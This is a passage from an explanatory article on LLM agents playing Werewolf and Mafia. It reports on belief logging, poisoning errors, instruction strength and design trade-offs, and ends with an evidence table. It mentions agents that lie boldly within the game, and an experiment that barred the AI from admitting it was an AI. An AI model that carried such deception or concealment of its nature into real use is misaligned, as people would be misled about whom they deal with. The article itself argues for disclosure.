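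The record showed the most about the witch, who can poison one player per game. In 200 games without the estimates, witches poisoned 29 players, 22 of them on their own side. In 200 games with the estimates, they poisoned 11, four of them on their own side. They poisoned seven werewolves in both sets, so the improvement came from poisoning fewer innocent players, which win rates alone would not have shown.

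The same records include games in which Gao and colleagues instructed some agents more forcefully to follow their top suspect. Agreement with the estimates rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village won 36% of 80 games, compared with 41% without the stronger instruction. The drop could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to adopt the stronger instruction.

The village won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves received estimates, and 25.3% when only the village received them. This difference may also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.2 standard errors with 150 games in each condition.

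These records compare the agent's move with a separate calculation, so they can't show what the LLM believed or whether it meant to deceive anyone. All 1,080 games were between AI players. In a mixed group, the log would include what people said, so those people should know who can read it and for how long. Gao and colleagues review batches of games before changing an agent's instructions, which is worth copying because one bad result may be bad luck.

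### One agent can't serve every purpose

An enjoyable opponent can lie boldly, hide its reasoning and stick to a false story for the whole game, but a useful ally needs to give reasons others can check and change its mind when the evidence changes. If one program plays both roles, its style must not visibly change between them.

An experiment may need settings that would make a poor product. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the random timer and constant disagreement helped isolate the effect of personality, but few people would want a teammate who disagreed with everything and might not respond when spoken to. The experiment's ban on admitting to being an AI would also be unlawful in most products sold in the EU.

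A workplace agent should have no hidden role. It should disclose what it is and, as the European Commission expects of AI agents, whom it acts for. If it represents one side in a negotiation, it can keep that side's limits private without making false statements about them. Changing the instructions of an agent trained to win at Werewolf may not be enough to prepare it for this work.

The table gives a starting point for each choice. "Judgement" marks advice that no study has tested directly.

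| Choice | Evidence | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the AI in public products | EU law generally requires disclosure | People may treat it less generously, and a guessing game becomes impossible | Clear legal duty; judgement on games where players guess |
| In research, announce an AI and name it afterwards | Mafia trial did this | Players spend time looking for the machine | Judgement |
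| Let the agent read the chat before deciding to speak | Mafia agent wrote about as often as people | Extra computing and delay | Weak; no comparison with other timing rules |
| Use speech with neutral names and voices | *Verbal Werewolf* ran with little noticeable delay | Less chance to check a statement first | Very weak for speech; judgement for voices |
| Give public reasons and show private beliefs after the game | Players complained about unexplained votes | Some useful evidence stays hidden | Judgement |
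| Change plans only for a clearly better one | 71 people saw fewer extremes in the balanced type | Gives up some perfect performances | Weak; impressions only |
| Be friendly to people and strict about claims | A contrarian AI harmed safety and discussion among 905 people | May still agree too easily | Moderate for avoiding constant disagreement; judgement for the mixture |
| Log beliefs and review them in batches | Showed fewer wrong poisonings in AI-only games | False alarms and loss of privacy | Moderate for finding errors; untested with people |
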